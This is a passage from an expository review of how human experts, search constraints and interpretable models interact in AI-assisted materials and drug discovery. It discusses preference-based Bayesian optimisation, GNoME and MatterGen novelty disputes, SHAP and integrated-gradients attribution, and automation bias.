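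In a later system, the user compares curves instead of rating them. Biswas, Funakubo and Liu (2026), in *Human-AI Collaborative Autonomous Experimentation With Proxy Modeling for Comparative Observation*, convert these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

where $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the scores of the two curves. If one curve scores a point more than another, the user should prefer it 73% of the time, and with a two-point difference, 88%.

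To save the user effort, a program does most of the voting. It finds the earlier curve that looks most like the new one and gives the new one the same vote. The user reviews these votes in batches of 15 or 30 and corrects the wrong ones. On recorded microscope data, the user changed 16–25% of the votes on average, and the 2026 paper concludes that the program reduced human voting by at least 75%. But the user still had to look at every vote to find the wrong ones, so the program reduced the user's effort by less than it reduced their voting.

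The program also made more mistakes when the search reached a new kind of curve, because no earlier curve resembled it. An expert's opinion matters most for these curves, so reviewing only a random sample of votes to save time would be risky.

In these tests, the user's choices led to cleaner curves than a search for the largest loop area did. The comparison is a little unfair because the user wanted both a large area and low noise, while the search's formula measured only area. A formula that also penalised noise might have done as well.

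### Choosing between drug molecules

Drug discovery involves trade-offs that are hard to put into a formula. For example, adding a bulky group to a molecule can make it bind more strongly to its target but also make it less soluble or more toxic. In *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025), a chemist chose between pairs of molecules, and a Bradley-Terry model learned a score from the choices. The system, CheapVS, used this score to decide which molecules to put through a slow calculation of binding strength.

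The researchers tested CheapVS on a library of 100,000 molecules and two proteins that existing drugs act on, EGFR and the dopamine receptor DRD2. One chemist made 2,200 choices in about ten hours, or one every 16 seconds. For EGFR, the chemist could see each molecule's structure and its values for binding strength, weight, solubility in fat and half-life in the body. After examining 6% of the library, CheapVS had found up to 16 of 37 known EGFR drugs and late-stage candidates. A search for strong binding alone found about eight, and a random search would find about two. For DRD2, CheapVS found up to 37 of 58.

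These are large differences, but binding strength alone is a weak baseline. It leaves out both the chemist and the other three properties, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of the chemist's judgement from the value of the extra information. A fixed formula using all four properties would have been a better comparison. The chemist may also have recognised some of the known drugs or their close relatives from their structures. Dang and colleagues ran the EGFR search only twice and the DRD2 search once, and did not test any molecules in a laboratory. Judging the search by whether it finds known drugs also favours a conventional idea of what a drug looks like, which might not help in finding an unconventional drug.

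A chemist can reasonably spend ten hours on one project, but a robot shouldn't have to wait for every answer. In *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?*, Kristiadi and Strieth-Kalthoff (2024) collected feedback in a separate process while the search continued. On toy problems and chemistry datasets, even a few comments at random times could improve the search. Waiting matters less when the experiments are slow. The conference poster *Human-in-the-Loop Enhances Autonomous Polymer Phase Mapping* proposes human involvement for polymer blends, which can need hours or days of heating.

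### Wrong and inconsistent experts

Experts can be confident and wrong, so the usual protection is to reduce their influence as the search proceeds. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) offers a "no-harm guarantee" on this basis, even against deliberately bad advice. But the guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it applies as the number of experiments grows without limit. Such a guarantee would still have held when the chemist with the wrong furnace temperature wasted eight of 50 experiments. Reducing experts' influence on a fixed schedule also makes good advice fade as quickly as bad advice.

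*Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts* (Xu, Adachi and colleagues, 2024) instead describes an algorithm that adjusts its trust in the expert according to the data. In each round, the algorithm produces one candidate by the ordinary method and another that takes the expert's earlier answers into account. It considers the second candidate only if the measurements so far haven't ruled it out as the best and testing it would still give the model enough information. If the algorithm can't predict the expert's opinion of that candidate, it sends it to the expert to accept or reject. Xu and colleagues prove that even consistently bad advice won't worsen the long-run rate of progress, and that requests to the expert become rarer over time. Bad advice can still slow the search if the initial trust is high.

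These protections apply to beliefs about where to look, because experiments can disprove them, but not to preferences about what to look for. If a microscope user votes for an uninformative kind of curve, or a chemist gives too little weight to toxicity, the search will find what they asked for and count it as a success. Only a test outside the search, such as a toxicity experiment, would reveal the problem.

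Preferences can also contradict each other. A chemist might prefer molecule A to B because it is more soluble, B to C because it binds more strongly, and C to A because it seems safer. No set of scores can reproduce all three choices. The Bradley-Terry model fits them best by giving the molecules equal scores, so a conflict between criteria looks the same as indifference. Xu and colleagues criticise models that assume people can always rank their options accurately and estimate a range for the expert's opinion instead of a single value.

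Some of the apparent inconsistency in a scientist's choices may arise because the model used to predict them is too simple. Dang and colleagues predicted their chemist's choices correctly 61% of the time using a weighted sum of separate properties, and 74% of the time when they allowed for combinations of properties. Showing the scientist some pairs again later in the session would help show how much of the remaining error is due to inconsistency.

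### Simulated experts

Part of the evidence for many of these methods comes from simulated experts, which cost less than real ones and can repeat a task hundreds of times. Xu and colleagues use one that has access to the true value of every candidate but makes random mistakes. In their example, it accepts the best candidate about 95% of the time. They also tested their method with human experts on battery design and report that it outperformed earlier methods.

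Random mistakes are fairly easy for an algorithm to handle because they tend to cancel out. A real scientist is more likely to hold a mistaken theory, which produces the same mistake repeatedly. Deliberately wrong priors, like those in the πBO and HapBO tests, have consistent errors but are unrealistically bad everywhere. A more realistic simulated expert would be right about familiar materials and wrong about unfamiliar ones, where a discovery is more likely. It would also share some errors with the surrogate model, since scientists and models often learn from the same published results.

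Measuring how well scientists judge real candidates requires real experts, the same experimental budget with and without their input, and enough repetitions to separate their contribution from luck. Even a realistic simulation can't measure this, but contests between people, algorithms and teams come closer.

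## Who checks the constraints on the search, and what do they miss?

An expert's prior can lose influence as results come in, but a hard constraint applies throughout the search. Once a filter removes a candidate, nobody calculates its properties or makes it, so no later result can show that the filter was wrong. People usually set the constraints before the run, and software applies them to thousands or millions of candidates.

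| Constraint | What it should keep out | What it can wrongly remove |
|---|---|---|
| Charge balance | Formulas whose positive and negative charges can't cancel | Alloys, which don't need to balance |
| Stability threshold | Compounds that would fall apart | Compounds that last despite a higher energy, like diamond |
| Allowed elements | Toxic, radioactive or very rare ingredients | Compounds that hold a toxic element safely |
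| Synthesisability | Compounds that nobody could make | Compounds that need an unfamiliar method |
| Cost | Materials too expensive to use | Expensive materials that could lead chemists to a cheaper relative |
| Novelty | Compounds that chemists already know | Known compounds with useful properties that nobody has measured |

Charge balance is easy to check by hand. In most oxides each oxygen has a charge of 2−, and the metals' positive charges have to add up to the same total. Calcium is 2+ and ruthenium can be 4+, so CaRuO₃ balances. The rule works well for oxides, but it would have removed copper-aluminium from the 2020 catalyst search, because both metals form positive ions.

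Synthesisability is much harder to check. A model can learn from compounds that chemists have made, but it has no reliable examples of compounds that can't be made, since a failed attempt may only mean that the method was wrong.

### What GNoME's filters let through

GNoME, Google DeepMind's search for stable crystals, produced a public list of 384,870 compounds predicted to be stable. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) argue that a predicted material should be credible, novel and useful. They examined parts of GNoME's output and found little evidence of compounds that met all three criteria.

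Some entries aren't credible because they fail charge balance. TbSmF₃₀ has thirty fluorines, but its two metals would normally balance about six. The predicted structure contains many fluorine molecules, which no known fluoride does. Robert Palgrave, one of the A-Lab's critics, gave the simpler example of H₂O₁₁ in 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* and said most high school students could see it was wrong.

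Other entries are credible but of little use. Cheetham and Seshadri counted 41,667 compounds, about 11% of the list, that contain radioactive elements such as actinium, promethium or plutonium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium-227. A one-line filter would have removed all of these compounds.

A missing constraint does more damage when an algorithm is maximising a score. Cheetham and Seshadri point out that ions such as telluride and iodide let lithium move easily through a crystal but tend to break down at a battery's voltages, while oxide and fluoride resist breakdown but hold lithium more tightly. An optimiser that scores only conductivity will therefore tend to favour materials that a battery can't use. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that people decide whether to specify conductivity,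 stability or ease of manufacture, and the system follows that decision.

Novelty filters are especially easy to get around. Yttrium and the 14 rare-earth elements that GNoME's critics count behave almost identically, so they usually mix at random when they share a crystal. A filter that compares the ordered structures used in DFT will count each arrangement as a different compound. If a known crystal has three kinds of rare-earth site, there are 15 × 14 × 13 = 2,730 ways to put three different elements on them. Most would lie close to the hull if the original did, so a stability threshold wouldn't remove them either.

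GNoME's list seems to contain many compounds of this kind. In one entry, TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄, the first three elements are all rare earths, so a chemist would read it as twelve rare-earth atoms to four cobalt, or three to one. Compounds with that formula are known for most rare earths. False ordering also lowers a crystal's symmetry. The four most common symmetry groups in GNoME's list all lack a centre of symmetry and cover about 35% of entries. In the ICSD, the catalogue of known crystals, only one of the 24 most common groups lacks a centre of symmetry, and it covers about 1% of entries.

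Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and matched every one to a known structure in the ICSD. Ten is a small sample, but ten matches out of ten would be unlikely if fewer than about three quarters of the whole list matched known structures.

Google DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in its paper. It said that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials, and that it had intentionally put new elements into known structures. The point about known structures is a fair reply to the ten matches, since Cheetham and Seshadri count new compositions in known structures as discoveries. It doesn't address the objection about false ordering, because a compound that differs from a known one only in an arrangement that won't form isn't a new composition in any useful sense. The critics accept that the method gives credible overall compositions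 and that the list probably contains some strikingly new compounds.

### Moving a stability threshold

Tight constraints cause errors that are harder to notice. Bisht and colleagues give the example of quasicrystals. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which is impossible for periodic crystals under the accepted rules of crystallography. The material turned out to be ordered without being periodic, and Shechtman won a Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation. A filter based on the accepted rules would have discarded the pattern as an error.

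Stability thresholds can exclude ordinary materials. Titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint, commonly occurs in three forms, and none of them is the form with the lowest calculated energy. A threshold of zero energy above the hull would reject all three. About half of the compounds in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database lie above the hull, so most searches allow some margin.

The size of the margin can change a headline result. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) reports that MatterGen, Microsoft's generative model for crystals, is more than twice as likely as earlier models to produce structures that are new and stable. The developers counted a structure as stable if it lay within 100 meV per atom of the hull. In the paper's referee reports, one referee pointed out that a threshold of zero would cut the number of stable structures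 by a factor of 6 using one database's hull, and by a factor of 25 using a larger database's. The referee was satisfied after the developers explained their definition.

To see what a team gains and loses by moving the threshold, suppose a pipeline has 100,000 candidates and chemists could make 1,370 of them if they tried every one.

| Energy above the hull (meV per atom) | Candidates | Can be made | Makeable compounds kept if the limit is here | Makeable compounds lost |
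|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 1,070 |
| Above 0, up to 25 | 3,000 | 450 | 750 | 620 |
| 25–50 | 4,000 | 280 | 1,030 | 340 |
| 50–100 | 12,000 | 240 | 1,270 | 100 |
| 100–200 | 30,000 | 90 | 1,360 | 10 |
| Above 200 | 50,000 | 10 | 1,370 | 0 |

Raising the limit from 25 to 50 meV adds 280 compounds that can be made and 3,720 failures. If an attempt costs 200 and a success is worth 3,500, testing a band is worthwhile when more than 5.7% (200/3,500) of its candidates can be made. That is true of the band from 25 to 50 meV, where 7% can be made, but not of the next band, where only 2% can.

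The average over the whole list can hide this. With the limit at 100 meV, 6.4% of the 20,000 candidates can be made, which is above the 5.7% needed to break even, so the search makes a profit of about 0.4 million. With the limit at 50 meV, the profit would be 2.0 million. A team should therefore judge a limit by the candidates closest to it.

In practice, the team doesn't have the full table. With a limit of 25 meV, it sees 750 successes and 3,250 failures, and those results contain no sign of the 620 compounds it excluded.

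### Experts choosing what to make

Experts often apply a second set of constraints when they choose which predictions to test in the laboratory. Montoya, Grimley and colleagues (2024) described their choices in unusual detail in *How the AI-assisted discovery and synthesis of a ternary oxide*. They were looking for new ternary oxides, here compounds of two metals and oxygen. Chemists considered these compounds well explored, and reports of new examples had been declining for two decades.

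Their software had searched 192 combinations of two metals with oxygen. It kept only formulas whose charges could balance, using the charges observed in experiments for each element, and ran DFT on those that a surrogate model predicted to be within about 200 meV per atom of the hull. The researchers then chose six combinations based on the number of stable compounds predicted, safety, likely uses and how thoroughly chemists had already explored each combination.

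The researchers overruled the calculations in some of these choices. They dropped calcium-cadmium because it is toxic, and two vanadium combinations because the ICSD already had about 20 entries for each. They included calcium-palladium, even though it looked weak in the calculations, because palladium is common in catalysts.

The researchers picked two predicted compounds from each combination and heated the ingredients while taking X-ray measurements. None of the 12 targets formed, but the calcium-ruthenium mixtures produced two phases that the team could not match to any known compound. The team isolated one of them by heating it for a long time at around 550 °C. It has about 1.6 calcium atoms for every ruthenium atom, and its structure is a stretched version of that of the known compound CaRuO₃. Its characteristic magnetic change occurs at 165 kelvin instead of 90. The other phase appeared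 only between about 800 and 1,100 °C, and the team couldn't isolate it.

The search found a promising area but not the right compounds. The expert selection probably helped, but the team didn't try six of the 192 at random for comparison. Montoya and colleagues conclude that AI had not yet truly accelerated the process compared with a normal discovery effort.

The experts and the software also missed the same problem. Many of the targets needed a precious metal to take on an unusually high charge. In CaRuO₄, for instance, ruthenium would have to be 6+, but it is 4+ in the starting material. The software accepted the formula because chemists have observed that charge somewhere. The researchers considered how common each charge is under ordinary conditions but still chose several such targets. Stabilising many of them would take oxygen pressures several orders of magnitude higher than the team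 used.

The result also casts some doubt on one of the team's filters. If a supposedly well-explored class of oxides still contained new phases, having 20 known compounds may not be a good reason to skip a combination.

Vasylenko's *Expert-supervised-AI Cycle from Hypothesis to Real-World Materials Discovery* describes a second case, in which an expert chose between candidates that the software couldn't separate. The goal was a solid that conducts lithium ions well enough for a battery. One model ranked sets of elements by their similarity to sets that chemists had already combined successfully, and another mapped which proportions were likely to be stable. Three sets looked about equally good, each containing lithium, silicon and sulphur plus either chlorine, bromine or iodine.

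The experts hypothesised that lithium would move more easily if the two negative ions differed in size. That favoured iodine, and the team made Li₇Si₂S₇I, a new lithium conductor. Later, replacing half the silicon with germanium improved its conductivity at low temperatures.

Here the expert contributed a physical idea that the models didn't contain. But Vasylenko's account gives no results for chlorine or bromine, so it doesn't show that the expert chose the best of the three. The case also shows the risk of turning advice into hard limits. A filter that banned iodides because they tend to break down in batteries would have removed this compound before anyone could test it.

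### Was MatterGen's test compound already known?

The developers of MatterGen knew about the problem of false ordering. A referee had objected that absence from a database was not enough to show that a compound was new. The referee cited the critique of the A-Lab, whose developers counted a compound as new if it was new to their platform. In response, MatterGen's developers wrote software that treats different ordered versions of the same disordered crystal as one structure. They also added 117,700 disordered crystals to the set of known structures.

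To validate MatterGen, Microsoft's researchers asked the model for a material with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals (GPa). Collaborators in Shenzhen tried to make four of its proposals and succeeded with one, TaCr₂O₆. The *MatterGen* paper described it as a novel material with a measured bulk modulus of 169 GPa and noted that its tantalum and chromium atoms were disordered.

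Another referee had already questioned the formula. Its six oxygen atoms need a total positive charge of 12 to balance them. Two chromium atoms in their usual 3+ state supply six, so tantalum would have to be 6+, which is not a stable state for it. The developers replied that some of the chromium was 4+. The referee accepted that this explained the formula but noted that chromium is not often seen in that state.

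Juelsholt later argued that the compound was already known. Chemists first reported a disordered oxide with the same structure and equal amounts of tantalum and chromium in 1971. That oxide was also in the reference data that MatterGen's developers used to check for novelty. Juelsholt's refit of the published X-ray data put the sample at 43% tantalum and 57% chromium, between the known compound's 50:50 and the target's 33:67. The refit also showed that about 10% of the sample was chromium oxide, compared with 2% in the developers' fit.

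Juelsholt traced the difference to an error in the original fit, which assumed that the atoms don't vibrate. This is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. The new estimate is also somewhat uncertain, because the developers did not describe their instrument well enough for Juelsholt to correct for it properly. But the referee's arithmetic supports the new estimate, since the charges balance exactly with equal amounts of tantalum at 5+ and chromium at 3+.

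It is less clear why the improved novelty check missed the match. Juelsholt suggests that the software can treat one structure as two if chemists have described it with different repeating units. The difference in composition could also be responsible. Nobody had reported the exact 33:67 composition, so by a literal definition the target was new. Juelsholt's stricter definition would count a new point in a known series of mixtures only if the mixture was unexpected or the exact composition has a special advantage. TaCr₂O₆ meets neither condition, and the known compound's reported bulk modulus of 181 GPa is closer to the requested 200 GPa.

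This definition seems better for judging a discovery, since otherwise anyone could generate endless new compounds by slightly changing the proportions. The calcium-rich ruthenium phase would then be debatable, although its magnetic behaviour is some evidence that the extra calcium matters.

One compound is weak evidence about MatterGen's output as a whole. Juelsholt could not identify other published MatterGen compounds as already known, except for some iron-based oxides that the developers had flagged as probably disordered. The developers report that the model regenerated up to 2,500 ordered and 8,250 disordered crystals from the ICSD that were not in its training data. Those crystals are not new, but they are good evidence that the model proposes materials chemists can make. Juelsholt did not contact the developers before publishing, and they do not appear to have replied publicly since.

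### When experts' habits are the constraint

These cases are a good argument for involving chemists, but chemists also impose unwritten limits by using the same ingredients and conditions as before. Jia and colleagues (2019) found that such habits had biased the published data on chemical reactions, and that models learned more from randomly chosen experiments. Shiryaev and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that chemists' preferences did not correlate with whether a reaction succeeded.

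Chemists' habits could mislead a model. If chemists nearly always heat one reagent to 150 °C and another to 200 °C, the model can't distinguish the reagent's effect from the temperature's, and it has no data on other combinations. Choosing reagents and temperatures at random separates the two effects. It also produces failures, which chemists seldom publish. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failures chose better conditions for making vanadium selenites than experienced chemists did.

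Shiryaev and colleagues argue that searches work best within chemical and physical constraints. One of their examples is a machine-learning search for lithium conductors that was 2.7 times as likely as random exploration to find a good one. This shows the model was better than chance, but not that constraints people chose helped.

The two positions are compatible if they refer to different kinds of limit. Some limits, such as a rule against H₂O₁₁, rest on well-tested chemistry. Others, such as a habit of heating to 150 °C, may come only from an old recipe. Random experiments need some limits too, because someone has to choose the range they are drawn from. Asking a language model to choose instead may not remove the bias. Bisht and colleagues gave open-ended scientific questions to 12 leading models from four providers and found that the models' hypotheses converged on similar ideas.

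### What a constraint review should record

Reviewers should first establish who set each limit and whether they chose it for this search or inherited it from another tool. They should then establish the reason for it, since a limit might reflect physics, safety, budget, convenience or habit, and these deserve different amounts of trust. A rule that a certain kind of compound never works needs an experiment to justify it, unlike a ban on toxic elements.

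The review should also count the candidates that each filter removed, because the largest cuts may have little to do with quality. In the InvDesMobility search for semiconductors, the filter requiring right-angled crystal cells removed 9,726 of 11,298 distinct structures in the first round, far more than any other filter. These counts depend on the order of the filters, so it helps to record how many candidates each filter would remove alone and how many would return if the team dropped it.

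Finally, the team should test a few candidates from just outside the limit, unless doing so would be dangerous. In the invented example, a random 100 of the 96,000 candidates above 25 meV would have about an even chance of containing nothing that can be made. A random 100 from the band between 25 and 50 meV would contain about seven successes, which at 3,500 each would more than repay the 20,000 spent on the test. If all 100 failed, the team could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of that band can be made. This is below the 5.7% needed to break even, so the limit could stay.

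## Does an interpretable model help scientists catch its mistakes?

Reviewers can challenge a written constraint, such as a ban on toxic elements, because they can read it. A trained surrogate model also scores some candidates higher than others, but the basis for its scores is spread over thousands or millions of numbers. Researchers can either build a model simple enough to read, such as a formula, or train an ordinary model and then calculate an explanation of its predictions. Unlike a readable formula, which is the whole model, an explanation added afterwards is only a partial description and can be misleading.

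### Models that people can read

A *descriptor* is a quantity calculated from simple properties of a material and used to predict a property that is harder to measure. *Artificial Intelligence for High-Throughput Discovery of Topological Insulators* (2018) presents one that applies to a family of alloys and uses only atomic number and electronegativity (how strongly an atom attracts shared electrons). A chemist can calculate it by hand and see at once what it leaves out.

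In organic chemistry, a model can be readable in a different sense, by showing the steps of a reaction as well as its product. *Interpretable Deep Learning for Polar Mechanistic Reaction Prediction* (2025) points out that most reaction models predict the product directly from the reactants, whereas chemists reason through the electron movements in between. Reactron, the model in *Predicting Chemical Reaction Outcomes Based on Electron Movements Using Machine Learning* (2025), predicts those movements, so a chemist can look for the step that goes wrong. Its developers report that its predictions are 100% valid, which presumably means that every predicted product is a possible molecule, not that it is the correct one.

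The course chapter *Explaining Predictions* describes a compromise in which an interpretable model is trained to imitate an uninterpretable one. The uninterpretable model can label any number of made-up inputs, so there is no shortage of training data. But the interpretable model explains the other one only where the two agree, so a reviewer should check how often they disagree.

### Materials Expert-AI

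One readable descriptor began as a rule that chemists had found themselves. In topological semimetals, two of the electrons' energy bands cross in a way that gives the material unusual electrical properties. Many of these compounds contain a square net, which is a flat, square grid of atoms. In *The role of delocalized chemical bonding in square-net-based topological semimetals*, Klemenz, Hay and colleagues (2020) derived chemical rules for predicting which square-net compounds are topological and identified over 300 candidates. Their rules don't rely on density functional theory (DFT), so they can also cover disordered compounds.

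The central rule uses a ratio called the tolerance factor:

$$t = \frac{d_{sq}}{d_{nn}}$$

Here $d_{sq}$ is the distance between neighbouring atoms in the net and $d_{nn}$ is the distance from the net to the nearest atom outside it. If these are 2.5 and 2.9 ångströms, $t$ is 0.86. A low $t$ means the net is fairly isolated, and theory predicts crossing bands for an isolated net with the right number of electrons. The best cutoff is about 0.96, but compounds with values near 1 may or may not have crossing bands.

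In *Materials Expert-Artificial Intelligence for Materials Discovery*, Liu, Jovanovic and colleagues (2023) tried to extract rules like this from experts' decisions. The experts chose 12 features, using measured values where possible, for 879 square-net compounds. They labelled each compound as topological or ordinary by comparing its energy bands with those of a theoretical square net. A Gaussian process then learned which combinations of features best separated the two groups, and the researchers turned the five strongest pairs into simple products and ratios.

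One of the five descriptors was the tolerance factor, which nobody had given to the software. The rediscovery was only partly independent, because the experts had supplied both distances and the labels. The other four were new. One multiplies the electronegativity of the net's atoms by an estimate of their size, and topological compounds tend to have values between 7 and 11. Since it depends only on the element in the net, chemists could calculate it across the periodic table and compare the results with what they knew about bonding. They concluded that bonds shared by more than two atoms (hypervalent bonds) matter more in these materials than anyone had realised.

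This process caught the experts' mistakes rather than the model's. When Liu and colleagues plotted the compounds by tolerance factor and the new descriptor, the two groups separated sharply and 44 compounds stood out. They rechecked the doubtful compounds with DFT and corrected 48 labels. The preprint's main text gives both numbers. With the tolerance factor alone, the groups had overlapped too much for anyone to notice the outliers.

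People used the descriptors to choose which compounds to recheck, then used DFT to determine whether the labels were wrong. But rechecking only the outliers favors the descriptors, because every corrected outlier makes them look better, while wrong labels that happen to agree with them stay in the data. Researchers could estimate how many errors remain by rechecking a random sample of the compounds that fit the descriptors.

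In the version published under the same title in *Communications Materials*, Liu, Jovanovic and colleagues (2025) also tested the model on compounds with the rock salt structure. They had trained it only on square-net semimetals, and they report that it correctly classified topological insulators, which conduct electricity on their surface but not inside. This is a harder test than more square-net compounds, because both the structure and the type of material were new. The value of this result depends on how well the model also rejected non-topological rock salt compounds, since a model that labeled every compound topological would also classify every topological insulator correctly.

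### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Most surrogates are too complicated to read, so researchers use *feature attribution*, which scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. A common method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players.

In a hypothetical example, a model predicts a reaction's yield from the temperature and the ligand, a molecule attached to the catalyst's metal atom. To leave a feature out, the software averages the model's predictions over many values of that feature.

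| Features the software uses | Predicted yield |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40% |
| Ligand only | 50% |
| Temperature only | 45% |
| Both | 75% |

Adding the ligand first raises the prediction by 10 points, from 40 to 50. Adding it after the temperature raises it by 30, from 45 to 75. SHAP averages the two:

$$\phi_{\text{ligand}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(50-40) + (75-45)\right] = 20$$

The same calculation gives the temperature 15 points. Together they account for the 35-point difference between the average prediction and this one. With more features, the software averages over every order in which it could add them, or over a sample of orders if there are too many.

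The ligand adds 10 points by itself, the temperature adds 5 by itself, and using them together adds another 20. SHAP splits those 20 equally between the two scores, so a chemist who reads only the scores might expect the ligand to work well at any temperature.

A bigger problem is that SHAP describes the model, not the chemistry. If chemists have always used each ligand at its own temperature, as described earlier, one model could predict yield from the ligand alone and another from the temperature alone. The two would make the same predictions for every reaction in the data, but SHAP would attribute differences in yield to the ligand in the first model and to the temperature in the second. Both attributions would describe their models correctly, and only an experiment that pairs a ligand with a different temperature could show which factor matters.

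### Explanations in an antibiotic search

Even so, an attribution can help scientists choose what to test. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong and colleagues (2024) measured how 39,312 compounds affected the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and human cells. They trained neural networks on the results and used them to predict the antibiotic activity and toxicity of 12,076,365 more compounds.

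For promising molecules, a search algorithm looked for a smaller piece that still had a high predicted activity score. The researchers called these pieces rationales and used them to group molecules into possible classes of antibiotic. They tested 283 compounds and found that the active ones were concentrated in the classes defined by rationales. One class worked against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA, and reduced MRSA infections in mice.

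A later review, *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, contrasts this approach with the discovery of halicin, an earlier antibiotic candidate found by a model that gave no explanations, and calls the change a "pivotal maturation". The rationales gave chemists a class of compounds to explore instead of scattered hits. A rationale shows which piece of a molecule raises the model's score, but that isn't enough to establish how the compound kills bacteria. According to the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, the team has "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds disrupt the proton motive force, the difference in charge and acidity across a bacterium's membrane that it uses for energy.

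The mouse results are good evidence for the compounds. They say little about whether the rationales would have helped anyone notice a wrong prediction.

### When random numbers predict as well as chemistry

A disputed study of reaction yields shows how easily people can read chemistry into a model that may have used little of it. In *Predicting Reaction Performance in C–N Cross-Coupling Using Machine Learning*, Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues (2018) modelled a palladium-catalysed reaction that drug chemists often use to join nitrogen to a ring of carbon atoms. The data covered 3,955 reactions, made from many combinations of a limited set of ingredients. These included 22 additives called isoxazoles, some of which poison the reaction. The team described each reaction with 120 calculated features, such as orbital energies and vibrations. A random forest, which averages many decision trees,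 predicted the yields accurately, and the team used the features most important to its predictions as clues to the reaction's mechanism.

Kangway Chuang and Michael Keiser at the University of California, San Francisco, then replaced the chemical features with random numbers, and the same algorithm did almost as well. In their *Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”* (2018), they concluded that the study's design could not distinguish a model trained on chemistry from one trained on random values.

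Random numbers work as features here because they identify each additive. When researchers split such data at random, almost every additive appears in both the training set and the test set. If an additive gave low yields in training, the model can predict low yields for its remaining reactions without any information about its chemistry. A model with real chemical features can take the same shortcut, and a ranking of its features will still look like chemistry because the features have chemical names.

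In UCSF's *Training computers to think more like scientists* (2019), Keiser said the features might still affect the yields despite the control result: "It just means that this machine learning study has failed to prove it."

The original team answered in *Response to Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling”* (2018) that the chemical model did significantly better than the random models on ingredients it had not seen in training. Jesús Estrada, a team member, told Chemistry World that a fair test should include extreme outcomes, because the random models can't predict those. The reply is reasonable, because a label that only identifies a molecule is useless for a new one. But it defends only the model's performance on new molecules, and the accuracy on the random split remains poor evidence of chemical insight.

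In *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning*, Chuang and Keiser call checks of this kind *adversarial controls*, which they define as experiments designed to make sure that a model's accuracy comes from meaningful patterns and not from quirks of the data.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Attribution was more successful in a study of the Molecular Transformer, a model that predicts the product of a reaction and had an accuracy of about 90% on reactions from US patents. Kovács, McCorkindale and Lee (2021), in *Quantitative interpretation explains machine learning models for chemical reaction prediction*, used a method called integrated gradients. It moves the input gradually from an uninformative baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$ and adds up the effect of each part $i$ on the output $F$:

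$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The researchers applied this method to the difference in probability between two plausible products, so the scores indicate which parts of the ingredients made the model rate one as more likely than the other.

In one test reaction, a new group attaches to a benzene ring that already carries a fluorine atom. The fluorine steers the new group to the opposite side of the ring, called the para position. The model predicted this correctly, but the attributions gave the fluorine almost no importance. Any organic chemist would find that suspicious, so the researchers replaced the fluorine with groups that steer the new group to a different position, called meta, but the model still predicted para.

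The bias came from the training data, where para products were so common in reactions of this type that a model could reach 98% accuracy on them by always choosing para. To confirm this, Kovács and colleagues trained the model on artificial data with different proportions of para and meta products and tested it on equal numbers of each. A model trained on balanced data predicted both equally often. When 10% of the training products were meta, longer training reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. When about 1% were, the model never learned to predict meta.

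They then looked for similar problems in the whole dataset and found that many test reactions had near-duplicates in the training set. When they split the data again, keeping reactions with similar products in the same set, accuracy fell for both the Molecular Transformer and WLDN5, a model with a quite different design.

| Test set | Molecular Transformer | WLDN5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 90.4% | 85.6% |
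| Product similarity to training set below 0.6 | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| Product similarity to training set below 0.4 | 74.6% | 69.3% |

Review worked as it should here, but the attribution was only the first step. A chemist had to know that fluorine matters, and the proof came from swapping the fluorine. In one swapped example, the attribution for the new group correctly pointed towards meta, but the model still predicted para. A reviewer who checked only whether that score made chemical sense would have been reassured by it.

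A simpler kind of explanation was also useful. For any prediction, the researchers could retrieve the training reactions that the model treated as most similar. When the model failed on a Diels–Alder reaction, a standard way of making six-membered rings, the closest matches were one faulty record and two reactions of another type. The whole dataset contained only seven reactions of the Diels–Alder form. A chemist can use this information because it shows that the model was trained on almost no relevant examples.

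### Do explanations make people more careful?

Kovács and colleagues had time to investigate one model, using reactions with known outcomes. Someone reviewing predictions during a run has less time, and may take an explanation as a reason to trust the prediction. That would increase *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

Experiments in other fields suggest that showing people how a model works can make them worse at catching its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran several experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw the model's workings and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups. Those who saw a short, clear formula were better at anticipating what the model would predict. But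 seeing the workings made people worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

Even experts may miss a model's mistakes when they can see what influenced its predictions. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians written cases with chest X-rays. Without help from a model, the clinicians' diagnoses were about 73% accurate. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy to about 62%. When the clinicians also saw images marking the areas that influenced the model, accuracy was about 64%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

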